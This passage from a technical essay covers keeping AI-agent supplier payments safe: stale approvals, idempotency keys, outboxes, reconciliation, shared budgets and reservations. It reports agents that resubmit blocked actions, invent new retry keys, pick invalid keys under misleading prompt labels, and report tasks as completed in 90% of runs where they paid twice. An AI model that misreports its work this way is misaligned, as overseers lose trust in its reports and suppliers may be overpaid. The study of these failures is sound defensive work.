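The last row is misleading if read alone. Removing only the integrity condition did no harm, but removing it together with the test for an earlier action let 15.0% of the harmful changes through, compared with 10.0% when only that test was removed. A programmer who deletes a rule because all the tests pass without it may be removing the only backup for another rule.

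They also tried five hazards missing from the original lists, such as an expired approval or an exhausted quota. The predicate check missed all five in every trial. The version check caught the three that changed the record and missed the two that depended on data in other tables. Payments depend on many facts stored outside the payment record, including whether the company has blocked the supplier.

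Adding the other table to the WHERE clause only partly fixes the problem. Suppose managers put invoices on hold by adding a row to a table of holds. The executor could add a condition that no hold exists for INV-204. This works if the hold is committed before the UPDATE starts. If the two overlap, the database may check a snapshot of the table taken before the hold was committed, and miss the hold. In a comparable test, Zheng and colleagues deleted files while another program was adding references to them. All 100 overlapping deletions still went wrong with the extra condition.

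Making both programs lock the same record first prevented all 100 unsafe deletions and raised the median time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds. For INV-204, the program that adds a hold and the executor would each lock the invoice row before doing anything else. If the manager's program locks it first, the executor waits, then checks for holds in a new statement and finds the one just added. This works only if every program that adds a hold takes the lock, including old ones.

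A lock inside one database can't cover a separate approval service. When the executor checked permission with such a service and then wrote to the database, 9.1% of scripted decisions were unsafe. These were exactly the cases in which somebody withdrew permission between the two steps. Santos-Grueiro's short-lived permit addresses this problem.

### Rechecking only what changed

Zheng and colleagues cite an earlier system, ATR, that also identifies which changes matter. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026) explain it in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* with the example of an agent that proposes an £80 refund when its limit is £100. The refund is still allowed if the limit falls to £90, but not if the limit falls to £50 or another worker issues the refund first. A version check treats all these changes alike. An executor that required the limit to be the same as at validation would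 also treat the drops to £90 and £50 alike, so a predicate for INV-204 should test that the amount is within the current limit.

ATR records the facts behind each pending action and the conditions that have to stay true. When a fact changes, ATR retests only the conditions that depend on it, then keeps the action, refreshes details that don't affect the decision (such as a customer's display name), sends the task back for replanning, or blocks the action. An ordinary conditional write can only proceed or refuse. In a payment pipeline, replanning would mean validating the payment again.

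Lyu and colleagues tested ATR on refunds, repairs to cloud computers and procurement. The procurement case is the closest to INV-204, with conditions on the request's state, the approved vendor, the budget, the limit for automatic approval and the authority to buy. In all 210,000 runs, ATR gave the response its developers had specified. But the runs repeated only 15 different changes and didn't involve a language model, so the number of runs adds little to the evidence from those 15 changes.

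In both studies, a version check stopped every harmful change to the record, and a complete set of conditions did so without blocking the harmless ones. Lyu and colleagues' version check rejected all of the harmless changes, compared with 80% in the other study, because every change in their test raised a version number. Both studies also found that checking only the record misses relevant changes stored elsewhere. After ATR had checked a refund, the researchers changed the refund policy, which was stored separately. A write conditional on the order's version alone went through in 100 of 100 runs, and a write that also checked the policy's version failed in all 100. These runs, too, repeated a single sequence of events.

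ATR adds its own risk because it depends on correct links between each fact and the conditions it affects. When Lyu and colleagues randomly deleted the link to the decisive condition in 1%, 5% and 10% of cases, ATR allowed 0.95%, 5.05% and 9.97% of the unsafe actions, and nothing else caught the error.

In return, ATR saves time. With 4,093 recorded facts, it took 9.3 microseconds, while testing everything took 2,596 microseconds. Both methods gave the right answer in every case. *Matoi* (2026), a later study of selective rechecking, found that neither reusing old evidence nor analysing everything afresh always took less work. Checking old evidence can take more work than reusing it saves, and if the evidence turns out to be out of date, the system has to do the new analysis as well.

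A supplier payment has perhaps a dozen conditions, so the executor should test them all rather than risk a missing link to save two milliseconds. ATR's four responses seem more useful for payments than its speed, because they allow a harmless edit to be handled differently from a withdrawn approval. However, agents can't be relied on to respond well to a refusal by themselves.

### If the record was already false

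Every check described so far detects only changes made after 09:00. If a fraudster replaced Northgate's account number before then, as in the earlier example, both readings match and the conditional write succeeds. Rereading the record more often would return the same fraudulent number.

Detecting a false record requires evidence from outside it. An employee can call Northgate on a number the company had before the account changed, or compare the account with the one that received earlier payments without complaint. Some banks can check whether the payee's name matches the account. The executor can't make the phone call, but it can check that someone has confirmed the account. The ledger might store the date when someone confirmed the current account with the supplier, and the UPDATE could require that date to be filled in. Any change to the account number would have to clear the date.

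A waiting period for new accounts is easier to automate but weaker. In the Baltimore fraud, the false account was two days old at the first payment. A rule against paying accounts less than 14 days old could have delayed that payment only until 5 March, eight days before the fraud came to light, so it would have helped only if somebody had called the vendor during the delay.

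## What should happen when a check fails or a payment's outcome is unknown?

If the conditional write changes no rows, the executor must refuse to pay. It must not try to repair the payment by changing the amount or account, because nobody would have checked the new version. Suppose the ledger now lists INV-204 at 11,980 euros instead of 12,480. The executor must not pay 11,980, because no validator has checked that amount and the executor can't tell whether it comes from a credit note or a typing error.

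An UPDATE that matches no rows doesn't show which condition failed, so the executor rereads the invoice, purely to explain the refusal, and logs the expected and actual values of every field that differs. The case then goes either to a person or back for fresh validation, and any later payment needs a new handoff.

| What the executor finds | What it does | Where the case goes |
|---|---|---|
| The bank account has changed | Refuses | To a person, who confirms the account with the supplier |
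| The amount has changed | Refuses | To fresh validation of the new amount |
| The invoice is already paid | Refuses | Nowhere, if the ledger identifies the earlier payment; otherwise to a person |
| The handoff has expired | Refuses, even if nothing else has changed | To fresh validation |
| The system of record is unreachable | Doesn't pay, and repeats the check until the handoff expires | To fresh validation once the ledger is back |

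A payment whose account number has changed goes straight to a person because a second validation would only read the same new number. The company should also limit the number of validations per invoice. Otherwise, an invoice that people edit all day could keep moving between the validator and the executor without anyone looking into it.

When the ledger is unreachable, the executor should not pay from the copy of the payment in the handoff. Otherwise, anyone who could take the ledger offline could also disable the check. This rule is the most tempting one to relax because the handoff's copy is complete.

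The database may also have carried out the UPDATE just before the connection failed. In that case, the executor will find version 18 and the status "payment in progress" when it retries. The executor should write its attempt number into the row when it claims an invoice, so that it can later tell its own claim from another run's.

### What a refusal should tell the agent

An agent may respond to a refusal by submitting the same action again. Zheng and colleagues tested this with four small open models, in cases where a check had blocked an action because of a harmful change and no retry was safe. The software gave each model one of four messages, and the table shows how often the model tried the action again.

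| Model | Version changed, with a possibly outdated copy | Version changed, with the current record | A precondition failed, with the current record | Which condition failed, with its current value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-8B | 43.3% | 9.8% | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.5% | 86.7% | 13.3% | 4.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 21.8% | 5.3% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All 1,839 blocked actions | 48.2% | 26.6% | 5.2% | 1.6% |

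The models behind these averages differed widely. Llama made about 85% of the retries in the second column, even though it had the current record, while the other three mostly stopped once they had it. Naming the failed condition lowered the overall rate by another 3.6 points, less than the five points that Zheng and colleagues had set in advance as the smallest difference that mattered.

Models did worst when the action had already taken effect but the copy of the data they read didn't show it yet. They retried in 81.9% of these cases with the first message and 1.9% with the last. In a payment pipeline, each retry would be an attempt to pay the same invoice again.

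The check stayed in the database throughout, so a better message only reduced the number of attempts the check had to block. Stronger models may well need less help. Still, a precise message takes almost no extra work, since the executor has already logged the values. Code can write it from a fixed list, such as "amount differs, expected 12480.00, found 11980.00", which keeps free text out of the reply.

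### When the bank's reply goes missing

Suppose every check passes. The executor claims INV-204 at 09:40, sends the instruction to the bank and has no reply after 30 seconds. The instruction may never have arrived, the bank may have paid but its reply was lost, or the bank may still be processing the instruction and pay in a few minutes. The executor gets the same timeout in all three cases.

If an agent resends a payment instruction that the bank has already carried out, the bank receives two valid instructions from the same customer and pays both.

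To prevent this, the executor sends the same identifier, called an *idempotency key*, with the first request and every retry. According to *Idempotent requests*, a page in the payment company Stripe's documentation, Stripe saves its response to the first request with a given key and returns that response if the key comes in again. It returns an error if the amount or any other parameter has changed. The retry for INV-204 therefore gets the saved response, and no second payment takes place. If the first request never arrived, the provider treats the retry as a new request and pays once.

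The table shows how many times Northgate gets paid. Every row except the second follows the scoring that *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) applied to agents after a timeout.

| Action after the timeout | Request never arrived | Paid, reply lost | Still being processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send again without the original key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Look up the payment, and send again without the key if nothing turns up | 1 | 1 | 2 |
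| Send again with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 |

### Why looking first is not enough

When a payment's outcome is unknown, the executor can ask the bank whether it has made the payment before trying again. This prevents a duplicate if the bank has already paid and its records are up to date. But if the first request is still in progress, the lookup finds nothing and the executor pays again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) recommends looking first when a service doesn't accept idempotency keys, and describes the remaining window for duplicates as small.

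In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) ran nine recent models on simulated office tasks and made some of their requests time out. When the action had taken effect and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of runs. When the request was still on its way and took effect 90 seconds later, they duplicated the action in 56% of runs, with GPT-6 Astra at 25% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 68%. Most of these actions were posts, emails and other tasks whose services didn't accept idempotency keys, so the figures are not duplicate rates for payments. Across the failures in which the action did take effect, the same six models duplicated only 1.5% of the actions that accepted a key, which included card charges.

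Li also proves that better checking can't solve the problem. The first request may have vanished, or it may take effect after a long delay, and until it does, every lookup gives the same result in both cases. A program that eventually pays in the first case must send a second request after some time T. It will do the same in the second case, and if the delay is longer than T, the supplier gets paid twice.

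Waiting helps only if the company knows the longest possible delay. When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking the outcome led to exactly one effect in 99% of Li's runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, the rate was only 84% even with an hour's wait, and the average task took 50 minutes. When software automatically attached a key to every action, the rate was 94% and tasks took a minute and a half.

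The first request has to include the key. Li found no duplicates in 432 retries that reused the original key. Of the 56 retries whose first attempt had no key, 68% produced a duplicate. In two more retries, the agent invented a new key, once by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both produced duplicates.

### Who chooses the key, and how long it lasts

Ordinary code should create and save the key, for the same reason it should supply the version number. In the *RetryBench* experiments, Liu and colleagues showed models the valid key along with an invalid one. GPT-5.6 Luna used the valid key in 39 of 40 attempts when the prompt labeled the invalid one an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose the valid key every time. The tasks came from software development, and the researchers deliberately put the invalid key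 in the prompts, so the results show that the mistake is possible but not how common it is.

Recalculating the key for each attempt is also risky. *Verified Tool Calls* builds it from the agent, the action, the details of the request and a rounded timestamp. If a retry falls in the next time slot, the recalculated key will be different and the payment can go out twice. A random key that is saved once for each payment and reused for retries avoids this problem.

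Some interfaces don't require a key. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found that the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a standard for purchases by agents, requires one on its ordinary web interface but accepts purchases without one through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools.

Even a correct idempotency key prevents duplicate payments only while the provider stores it. Stripe keeps keys for at least 24 hours on the older version of its API and uses a 30-day window on the newer one. Lead Bank keeps them for 48 hours. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025) proposes an internet standard for these keys but leaves the retention period to each provider. The draft had an expiry date of 18 April 2026.

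Suppose the executor sends INV-204 at 09:40 on a Friday and crashes before it receives a reply. Somebody restarts it at 09:00 on Monday, more than 71 hours later, and it retries with the saved key. If the provider has deleted the key by then, it treats the request as new and pays again.

Sharma (2026), in *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files*, reproduced this failure with a simulated payment provider. Sharma killed the test program after it charged for an order but before it saved its progress. When it restarted, the key had expired, and it charged for the order again. When the provider kept the key for longer, the same crash and retry led to only one charge. Sharma also generated 630 payment pipelines and looked for settings that would allow such failures. Simulating only five-minute outages would have found 15% of the defects, and finding all of them took a 12-hour outage.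 The pipelines were synthetic, so these percentages don't apply to real companies, but a company that tests only brief outages could easily miss the weekend case.

The executor should therefore save the time of the first attempt and stop retrying before the key can expire. According to Stripe's *Advanced error handling*, a customer who still has no result after 24 hours shouldn't retry with either the old key or a new one. The customer should look up the payment and contact Stripe if the outcome is still unclear. An internal server error doesn't prove that the payment failed, according to the same page. On the older interface, a retry with the same key returns the saved error, even if the first request moved money.

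A key also can't detect a payment that somebody else made, such as a colleague paying INV-204 by card, because that payment has a different key or none. Zheng and colleagues tested a check that looked for its own marker instead of the effect itself, and it let through a quarter of the actions that had already taken effect. So the executor still needs to check the invoice's status.

### The ledger and the bank cannot commit together

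None of this would be necessary if one transaction could cover both the ledger and the bank. Two databases can do this with a *two-phase commit*. Each prepares its change, guarantees that it can complete it, and waits for a coordinator to tell both to finish or both to cancel. Banks don't normally let a customer's ledger take part in one, because the bank would have to hold a half-finished payment for as long as the customer's computer was down. Sharma notes that once a payment company has moved the money, cancelling the customer's own transaction doesn't bring it back.

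The company can still make sure that it never forgets a payment it has decided to make. A *durable outbox* is a table, in the same database as the ledger, that lists the requests waiting to go out. The executor claims the invoice and adds the request in one transaction:

```sql
BEGIN;

-- the conditional UPDATE that claims INV-204 goes here;
-- continue only if it changed one row

INSERT INTO payment_outbox
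       (idempotency_key, reference, bank_account, amount, currency)
VALUES (:key, 'INV-204', :approved_account, 12480.00, 'EUR');

COMMIT;
```

A separate program, called a relay, reads the outbox table and sends each request to the bank. If the computer crashes before the commit, the invoice is still unpaid and the outbox is empty. If it crashes afterwards, the request is still in the outbox when the relay restarts, as in the paid-order example in arc42's software design reference page *Transactional outbox*.

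The outbox can send the same request more than once. Richardson's *Pattern: Transactional outbox* notes that the relay might crash after sending a message but before recording that it has done so, and will then send it again. Because the outbox only ensures that the request goes out at least once, the key is needed to stop the bank from acting on it more than once.

A request can also become stale while it waits in the outbox. For example, the handoff for INV-204 expires if the relay is down for two hours. Before the relay first tries to send a request, it should record that it is about to do so. It can then safely cancel any expired request that has no such record, because the bank has never seen it. A request with a record may already have led to a payment, so the relay has to find out what happened instead of deleting it.

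### AID-Guard and the replacement payment

Eventually somebody will want to stop waiting and pay Northgate again. *AID-Guard*, a design by Tong, Dai and Guo (August 2026), sets out when this is safe. It allows retries and replacements only with services that meet one of two sets of conditions, called provider contracts.

Under the *atomic* contract, which suits changes inside the company's own database, the service makes the change, uses up the permission and records the result in one transaction. The *controlled-idempotent* contract is for outside services. AID-Guard first saves the attempt in an outbox. The service must tie the idempotency key to the exact request, return the saved result for an identical retry, refuse a changed request with the same key, and let the customer look up the final result without resending the request.

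If a service meets neither contract, AID-Guard can still send it a request. If the reply goes missing, AID-Guard treats the permission as used and allows neither a retry nor a replacement until someone establishes what happened. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) has a similar rule, under which a timeout or missing receipt doesn't release what the company has set aside for the action. This keeps the company from paying twice, but a payment can get stuck and the supplier may have to wait.

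Before allowing a replacement payment, AID-Guard requires both proof that the original had no effect and a *delivery fence*, which stops the original from taking effect later. Without the fence, the original could still go through after the replacement, even if a lookup had correctly shown that the bank hadn't paid yet.

Tong and colleagues tested the design with Stripe's test mode, which moves no real money:

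| Test | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal payments, identical retries, changed requests and similar cases | 210 | All matched the predicted outcome |
| Cancel the first payment, try to confirm it late, then send a replacement | 30 | Stripe refused every late confirmation; one payment each time |
| Confirm and cancel the same payment at once | 30 | The cancellation won every time |
| Crash after Stripe cancels but before AID-Guard records it | 10 | AID-Guard looked up the cancellation, then sent one replacement |

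The thirty trials produced no duplicates, but that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%, even if the trials were independent. The cancellation went through first in every race, so only separate trials without a race covered the more dangerous case, in which the payment goes through first. In another experiment, Tong and colleagues removed the fence from AID-Guard and also found no duplicates, because the service's own safeguards still worked. The results are therefore better evidence for choosing a service with good safeguards than for AID-Guard's own contribution.

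The AID-Guard prototype is slow. A typical protected action took 6.8 seconds, compared with 2.9 without protection, and recovery after a lost reply took 10 seconds on average. At that speed, 171 payments made one after another would take almost 20 minutes. In a test where each action had to match its approval exactly, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 20 of 48 ordinary tasks with AID-Guard, compared with 41 without it. Across the two models tested, most of the additional failures happened because the model wrote different values from the approved ones. If code copied the approved values instead, the pipeline should avoid most of these failures.

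### Reconciliation with the bank statement

*Reconciliation* means comparing the company's own records with the bank's. Each payment on the statement should match one request in the outbox, and each request the relay has sent should eventually match one payment. Matching requires the invoice reference in the transfer's message, because a supplier may receive two instalments of the same amount to the same account.

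If the statement shows one payment for INV-204 and the ledger still lists it as "payment in progress", the software can mark the invoice as paid. Two payments for one request mean Northgate has been overpaid. A payment with no matching request went out by another route, such as a manual transfer on the bank's website, and somebody should find out why.

A missing payment is harder to interpret because the bank may not have processed it yet. Sharma describes an earlier system, ReconStream, that waits until a source's stated deadline for delivering its records before reporting a result. For INV-204, the company would wait for the statement that covers the whole processing period. Even then, it should pay again only after the bank confirms that it has rejected the first instruction or can no longer carry it out.

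Reconciliation has to run whether or not an agent reports a problem. Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an action.

### Why getting the money back is a weak remedy

Software designers often handle a failed sequence of steps with *compensation*, an action that cancels the effect of an earlier step. If a booking system reserves a hotel room and then can't get a flight, it cancels the room. This works because the hotel accepts cancellations on terms both sides know in advance.

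A transfer that is final once the bank accepts it can't be cancelled this way, so the company depends on the recipient to return the money. Northgate would probably return a duplicate payment or deduct it from the next invoice, because it wants to keep the company as a customer. A thief won't return the money and may move it elsewhere within minutes. Compensation is therefore least reliable for the payments that do the most damage. It can also fail for small amounts, as it did with the $544 that the City University of New York lost.

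Compensation can also fail in the same ways as the original payment. A refund request can time out, and a retry without a key may refund the money twice. Even a successful refund leaves the company without its money for a while. For this reason, Li counts a double charge as a failure even if the agent refunds it later.

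## How can shared limits and pending approvals stay valid while other payments proceed?

Suppose the team that buys from Northgate may spend 50,000 euros a day and has already spent 35,000. INV-204, at 12,480 euros, would bring the total to 47,480. INV-311, a 9,000-euro invoice from another supplier, would bring it to 44,000. Either payment fits alone, but together they would bring the total to 56,480, over the limit.

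If two executors handle the invoices at the same moment, both read 35,000, both find enough room and both pay. Checking each invoice's record can't reveal the problem, because neither invoice has changed. INV-204 is still at version 17 and matches its handoff, and INV-311 matches its own. The team's total is out of date, but neither record includes it.

*Global Coherence* (2026) proves that, in general, agents that each check only their own spending can't protect a shared budget. It proposes either checking the total in a single authoritative ledger at commit or splitting the budget into fixed quotas. Quotas are simple but inflexible. If the company divided the remaining 15,000 euros equally between the two executors, each could spend only 7,500, and neither could pay its invoice even though the budget could cover one of the two invoices.

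The code that divides the budget can also have bugs. *Concordat* (2026) describes a software library that lets an agent give part of its budget to another agent. An early version let an agent increase its own budget by transferring a negative amount.

### Checking the total in the ledger

Adding the day's total to the conditional write on INV-204 isn't enough. The two executors write to different rows, so neither has to wait for the other, and both can add up the day's payments before either has committed. The total needs a row of its own that both executors must change:

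```sql
BEGIN;

UPDATE team_budgets
SET    used = used + 12480.00
WHERE  team = 'operations'
  AND  budget_day = CURRENT_DATE
  AND  used + 12480.00 <= daily_limit;

-- continue only if this changed one row;
-- then claim INV-204 and add the request to the outbox

COMMIT;
```

Suppose the executor for INV-204 updates the budget total first. As with the conditional write on an invoice, the executor for INV-311 has to wait. Its condition then fails against the new total of 47,480, so INV-311 stays unpaid. If the budget has room but the claim on the invoice fails, the executor cancels the whole transaction, which returns the amount to the budget.

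A payment often has to fit several limits at once. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, checks the daily, weekly and monthly totals and reserves the amount in all of them as one step. It also lets a company keep several policies, such as one for daily operations and one for emergencies, and approves a payment if any matching policy allows it. A company that wanted an absolute ceiling would therefore have to write it into every policy, because a payment that one policy blocks could pass under another.

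### MasuGate: when is a decision still valid?

A company with many such rules would have to build each one into its payment code and edit that code whenever a rule changed. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, by Peng and Wu, presents MasuGate, which keeps the rules in short separate programs and protects the facts they depend on until the payment takes effect. Five sample changes to a budget rule required edits to 4 lines of trusted code with MasuGate, compared with 22 when the rules were part of that code.

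Peng and Wu call those facts *policy state*. It includes the team's total and any other changeable fact that a rule uses, such as stock levels or earlier refunds. Two payments can conflict through policy state even if they involve different invoices, suppliers and bank accounts, because one can change a number used in the decision on the other.

Their test of correctness is *policy-state serializability*. The payments may overlap in time, but there must be some order in which the system could have handled them one by one, with the same decisions, the same payments and the same final totals. In that order, every decision must follow from the policy state immediately before it. For the i-th request, the decision is

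dᵢ = Pᵢ(reqᵢ, Qᵢ(Sᵢ, reqᵢ))

where Sᵢ is the policy state just before the request, Qᵢ looks up the facts that the rule needs, and Pᵢ is the rule, which returns "allow" or "deny". The next state is

Sᵢ₊₁ = Eᵢ(Sᵢ, reqᵢ) if dᵢ is "allow", and Sᵢ₊₁ = Sᵢ if dᵢ is "deny"

where Eᵢ is the payment's effect on the policy state. With INV-204 first, the total goes from 35,000 to 47,480 and the rule denies INV-311. With INV-311 first, it goes to 44,000 and the rule denies INV-204. Either result is acceptable. Paying both isn't, because no order produces it. The order must also respect the clock, so a payment that finished before another request began has to come first.

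The definition doesn't determine which invoice should take priority. If the company cares, for instance because one supplier charges interest on late payments, it needs a separate rule.

Peng and Wu prove that MasuGate meets the condition if it protects every fact that a rule reads or a payment changes. The total must stay protected from when the rule reads it until the payment has changed it. If the software releases the total in between, another payment can use the same 15,000 euros. Programmers have to declare which facts each rule and payment involves. As with commit-time authorization, the guarantee fails if they leave one out or if a program bypasses the protected route.

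### Tests of the shared limit

In the main test, 256 simulated transfers competed for a budget that covered only 50. Software that checked the budget and then paid, without coordinating the transfers, completed an average of 79.4 over five runs. Cedar, an existing program for evaluating policies, averaged 80.8. It applied the rule correctly, but other transfers changed the total after the calling program had supplied it. MasuGate completed exactly 50, as did a single lock on the whole system and a hand-written database transaction.

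The size of the overspending is weak evidence about real companies, because all 256 transfers drew on one budget. The result of exactly 50 is more useful, because it held under much heavier competition than an accounts department is likely to produce.

Peng and Wu also simulated a procurement process with 256 orders, eight teams and sixteen items. Half the work went to a popular team and a popular item, and a fifth of the orders needed approval. Each order had to fit the team's budget, the stock and a daily limit on the cost of running the agent. The popular team had already used 9,000 of the 10,000 units in its budget, which left enough for one more order.

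| System | Orders completed | Orders that were valid |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit | 71.6 | 59.0 |
| Omnigent | 107.6 | 66.2 |
| MasuGate, either mode | 70.6 | 70.6 |

These figures are averages over five runs. Microsoft's toolkit never exceeded the agents' daily cost limit, because its cost counter checks and charges in one step. It still broke a team budget and a stock limit in every run, because its decisions on those limits came before the database change they were meant to control. Peng and Wu chose this set-up, and both products might do better in a different one.

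All of these workloads were scripted and used no language model. They can still test whether the database enforces a limit when requests compete for it, because enforcement doesn't depend on how an agent chooses its actions. They don't show what agents do after a refusal.

Coordination added little overhead. With sixteen budgets and 10 milliseconds of work inside each protected interval, MasuGate completed 86.4 transfers per second, compared with 52.7 for the single lock. With no added work, the single lock was slightly faster. Even at 52.7 transfers per second, a batch of 171 payments would clear in just over three seconds. Most companies could therefore lock everything briefly without noticing a delay, but they couldn't keep everything locked while a manager decides whether to approve a payment.

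### When a payment waits for a person

Human review lengthens the gap between the check and the payment from milliseconds to hours. Suppose INV-204 goes to a manager at 09:10, when the team has spent 35,000 euros. INV-311 arrives at 09:20 and needs no review. The manager approves INV-204 at 10:00. INV-311 may have used part of the budget by then, so paying INV-204 without rechecking the budget could exceed the limit. The company has three ways to prevent this.

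- **Recheck after approval.** INV-311 goes out at 09:20. At 10:00 the software finds that INV-204 no longer fits and refuses it.
- **Hold the budget.** Nobody else can spend from the team's budget until the manager decides. INV-311 waits 40 minutes, and the software then refuses it because INV-204 has used the room.
- **Reserve the amount.** At 09:10 the software sets aside 12,480 euros, which leaves 2,520. It refuses INV-311 at once but could still pay an invoice for 2,000.

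Rechecking keeps the team from overspending. But if the recheck fails, the manager's time has been wasted, and somebody must tell Northgate why an approved invoice is unpaid. If this happens often, reviewers may reasonably stop taking care over decisions that the software discards.

Creating a *reservation* must remove its amount from what other payments can use, in one atomic step. The payment may use the reservation only once, and cancelling the reservation must make the amount available again. Peng and Wu take the idea from O'Neil's 1986 escrow method for databases.

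The comparison used 64 clients, between 1 and 64 teams, and a one-second wait for approval. A tenth of the transfers needed approval, and other transfers competed for the same budgets. The table shows how many approvals became unusable and what share of unrelated transfers went through during the wait.

| Method | Approvals lost | Unrelated transfers, 8 teams | 16 teams | 64 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
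| Lock the whole system until the decision | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Lock the whole system briefly, then recheck | 100% | 100% | 89.5% | 13.9% |
| MasuGate, recheck | 100% | 100% | 75.0% | 18.0% |
| MasuGate, hold | 0% | 100% | 39.1% | 7.5% |
| MasuGate, reservation | 0% | 100% | 56.2% | 12.4% |

Rechecking lost every approval because the test always let a competing transfer use up the budget first. In the procurement simulation, where orders competed less directly, MasuGate's rechecking mode averaged 4.4 approvals per run and lost none of them. With rechecking, a company whose teams rarely come near their limits would lose few approvals and might not need reservations.

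The low figures for 64 teams are also less worrying than they look. Peng and Wu attribute them to queues in their prototype, where many approvals and competing transfers were outstanding at once. The measurement stops after one second, whereas unrelated payments have minutes or hours to go through during a real review. Payments from the same budget are affected for longer. A hold delays all of them, even those that would fit within the budget, while a reservation blocks only those that need the reserved money.

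Reservations can still block payments that the budget could have covered. If the manager rejects INV-204 at 10:00, the software refused INV-311 unnecessarily, and somebody has to submit it again. An agent that sends many doubtful invoices for review could tie up a whole day's budget without spending any of it. Reservations therefore need a time limit. *Right to History* (2026), a design for controlling agents' actions, can treat a missed deadline as a rejection, which releases four-fifths of the reserved cost and keeps the rest as a charge for the rejected request. That charge might discourage careless requests, but a payment budget should get the full amount back, because no money has left the account.

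If the limit is daily and the manager decides the next morning, the company has to choose whether INV-204 counts against the old day's budget or the new one. If it counts against the new one, the software must reserve the amount again, and that budget may already be used up.

Reserving part of a budget is easier for payments than for some other uses because an invoice usually needs no estimate, although a payment in a foreign currency may need a margin for the exchange rate. Calls to a language model do need an estimate. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 incidents of agents overrunning their budgets, tests software for agents that share an allowance for these calls. It reserves the estimated amount before each call and refunds the unused part afterwards.

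### What the software must still check after approval

A reservation protects only the amount. While the manager is deciding, a clerk may replace Northgate's bank account or the company may block the supplier. *Right to History* handles this by sending an approved action back through the whole checking process, with a marker that stops the software from charging the budget twice. *Guarded Commits* (2026) also checks the approval against the pending action at commit, and notes that a log entry can't replace this check because logs only describe past events.

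Repeating the whole validation can be wasteful if the validator's analysis took a long time. *Matoi*, a not yet peer-reviewed preprint by Zexun Wang of Ond Holdings, separates reusable analysis from permissions that the software must check again. Its example is a $73 customer refund, with a current limit of $80 per refund.

| Change after the analysis | Is the analysis still usable? | Is the refund still allowed? |
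|---|---|---|
| Somebody changes the colours of a dashboard | Yes | Only if the permission and shared budget still allow it |
| The refund falls to $50 | No, the software repeats it | Possibly, if the original permission covers it |
| The limit falls to $40 | Yes | No |
| The confirmation of the refund goes missing | Yes | No second refund; the software looks up the first one |

If the validator has found that invoice INV-204 describes the goods on the purchase order, the software can reuse that finding as long as neither document has changed. It must check the remaining budget, the manager's consent and the record of earlier payments again every time. Restoring an old value can make an earlier analysis usable again, but it doesn't make an old permission valid again. In the later version of Matoi, a permission that is withdrawn and then reinstated gets a new number, so a payment prepared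 under the old number can't proceed.

Wang's first tests included 60 trials in which two $73 refunds competed for a shared budget of $100. Exactly one refund went through each time. A later study used scripted plans from AgentDojo's simulated bank, again without a language model. In each of its two modes, Matoi completed all five legitimate transfers and refused all 35 combinations of attack and policy. But every attack tried to send money to the same unauthorized account, so a simple list of permitted recipients would also have blocked them. In five further trials per mode, the permission was narrowed after Matoi accepted the transfer but before it claimed it for sending. Matoi caught all five at the second check.

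### Reservations when the bank doesn't answer

If the bank's reply is lost and the software frees the 12,480 euros after an hour, the team can spend that money on INV-311. If the first payment did go through, the team is then over its limit.

MasuGate's prototype doesn't cover this case. Peng and Wu suggest reserving before contacting an outside service, then using, releasing or freezing the reservation according to what happened, but they leave the design and testing to future work. Matoi goes further and keeps the reservation for as long as the outcome is unknown. For each budget,

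q + Σ c(s) = Q

where Q is the original budget, q is the amount still available, and the sum covers the cost of every action that is waiting, sent, unknown or confirmed. An action leaves the sum only if Matoi cancels it before sending. With Q as the team's remaining 15,000 euros, an unanswered INV-204 leaves 2,520 available, exactly as it did during the manager's review.

Wang tested this by stopping programs, hiding replies and withdrawing permissions partway through. Of 312 actions that Matoi had accepted, 144 ended as confirmed, 132 as cancelled and 36 as unknown, and all 36 unknown actions kept their reservations. The budgets counted bytes of data, not money. When Wang withdrew permission before Matoi claimed the first action for sending, nothing went out. When Wang withdrew it just after the claim, the first action still went out in all 12 trials, and Matoi stopped only the second.

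The rule can lock up part of a budget indefinitely, so a company would need someone authorized to release the reservation once the bank confirms that it won't make the payment.

### Agents that work at the same time

Agents share records as well as limits. A validator may spend several minutes on a complicated invoice while other agents update the supplier's records. Locking the records would block those updates for too long, and restarting validation after every change could waste most of the work. In *CoAgent*, the software notifies an agent of what has changed, and the agent decides which parts of its work to redo.

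The software ranks the agents at the start and notifies each one only about changes made by agents ranked before it. Without a ranking, two agents could keep adjusting to each other's corrections forever. In one test, an agent copied a software setting that another agent was about to repair. After the notice, it corrected only that setting, 6.4 seconds after the repair. Under a version of the optimistic method described earlier, the agent started over and needed about 29 seconds.

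The researchers chose ten pairs of conflicting office and cloud-administration tasks and ran each pair ten times with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Without coordination, only 13% of runs ended correctly. CoAgent came within 5% of the accuracy of running the agents one after another and was 1.4 times as fast. Using locks was only 1.04 times as fast because the agents often waited for each other. Restarting after conflicts was slower than running the agents one after another and used 1.83 times as much model text.

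CoAgent's remaining errors came from five runs in which an agent received the notice but misjudged whether it mattered. Such errors may be tolerable in a validator's draft analysis, where later checks can still catch them, but a spending limit that fails in 5% of conflicts is too unreliable. CoAgent classes payments as irreversible, so instead of relying on notices, it blocks each payment until every agent ranked earlier has finished. One slow agent could therefore delay INV-204 past its batch, even if that agent's work had nothing to do with the invoice. A reservation in the ledger delays only payments that need the same money.

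## Which payments should go to a person?

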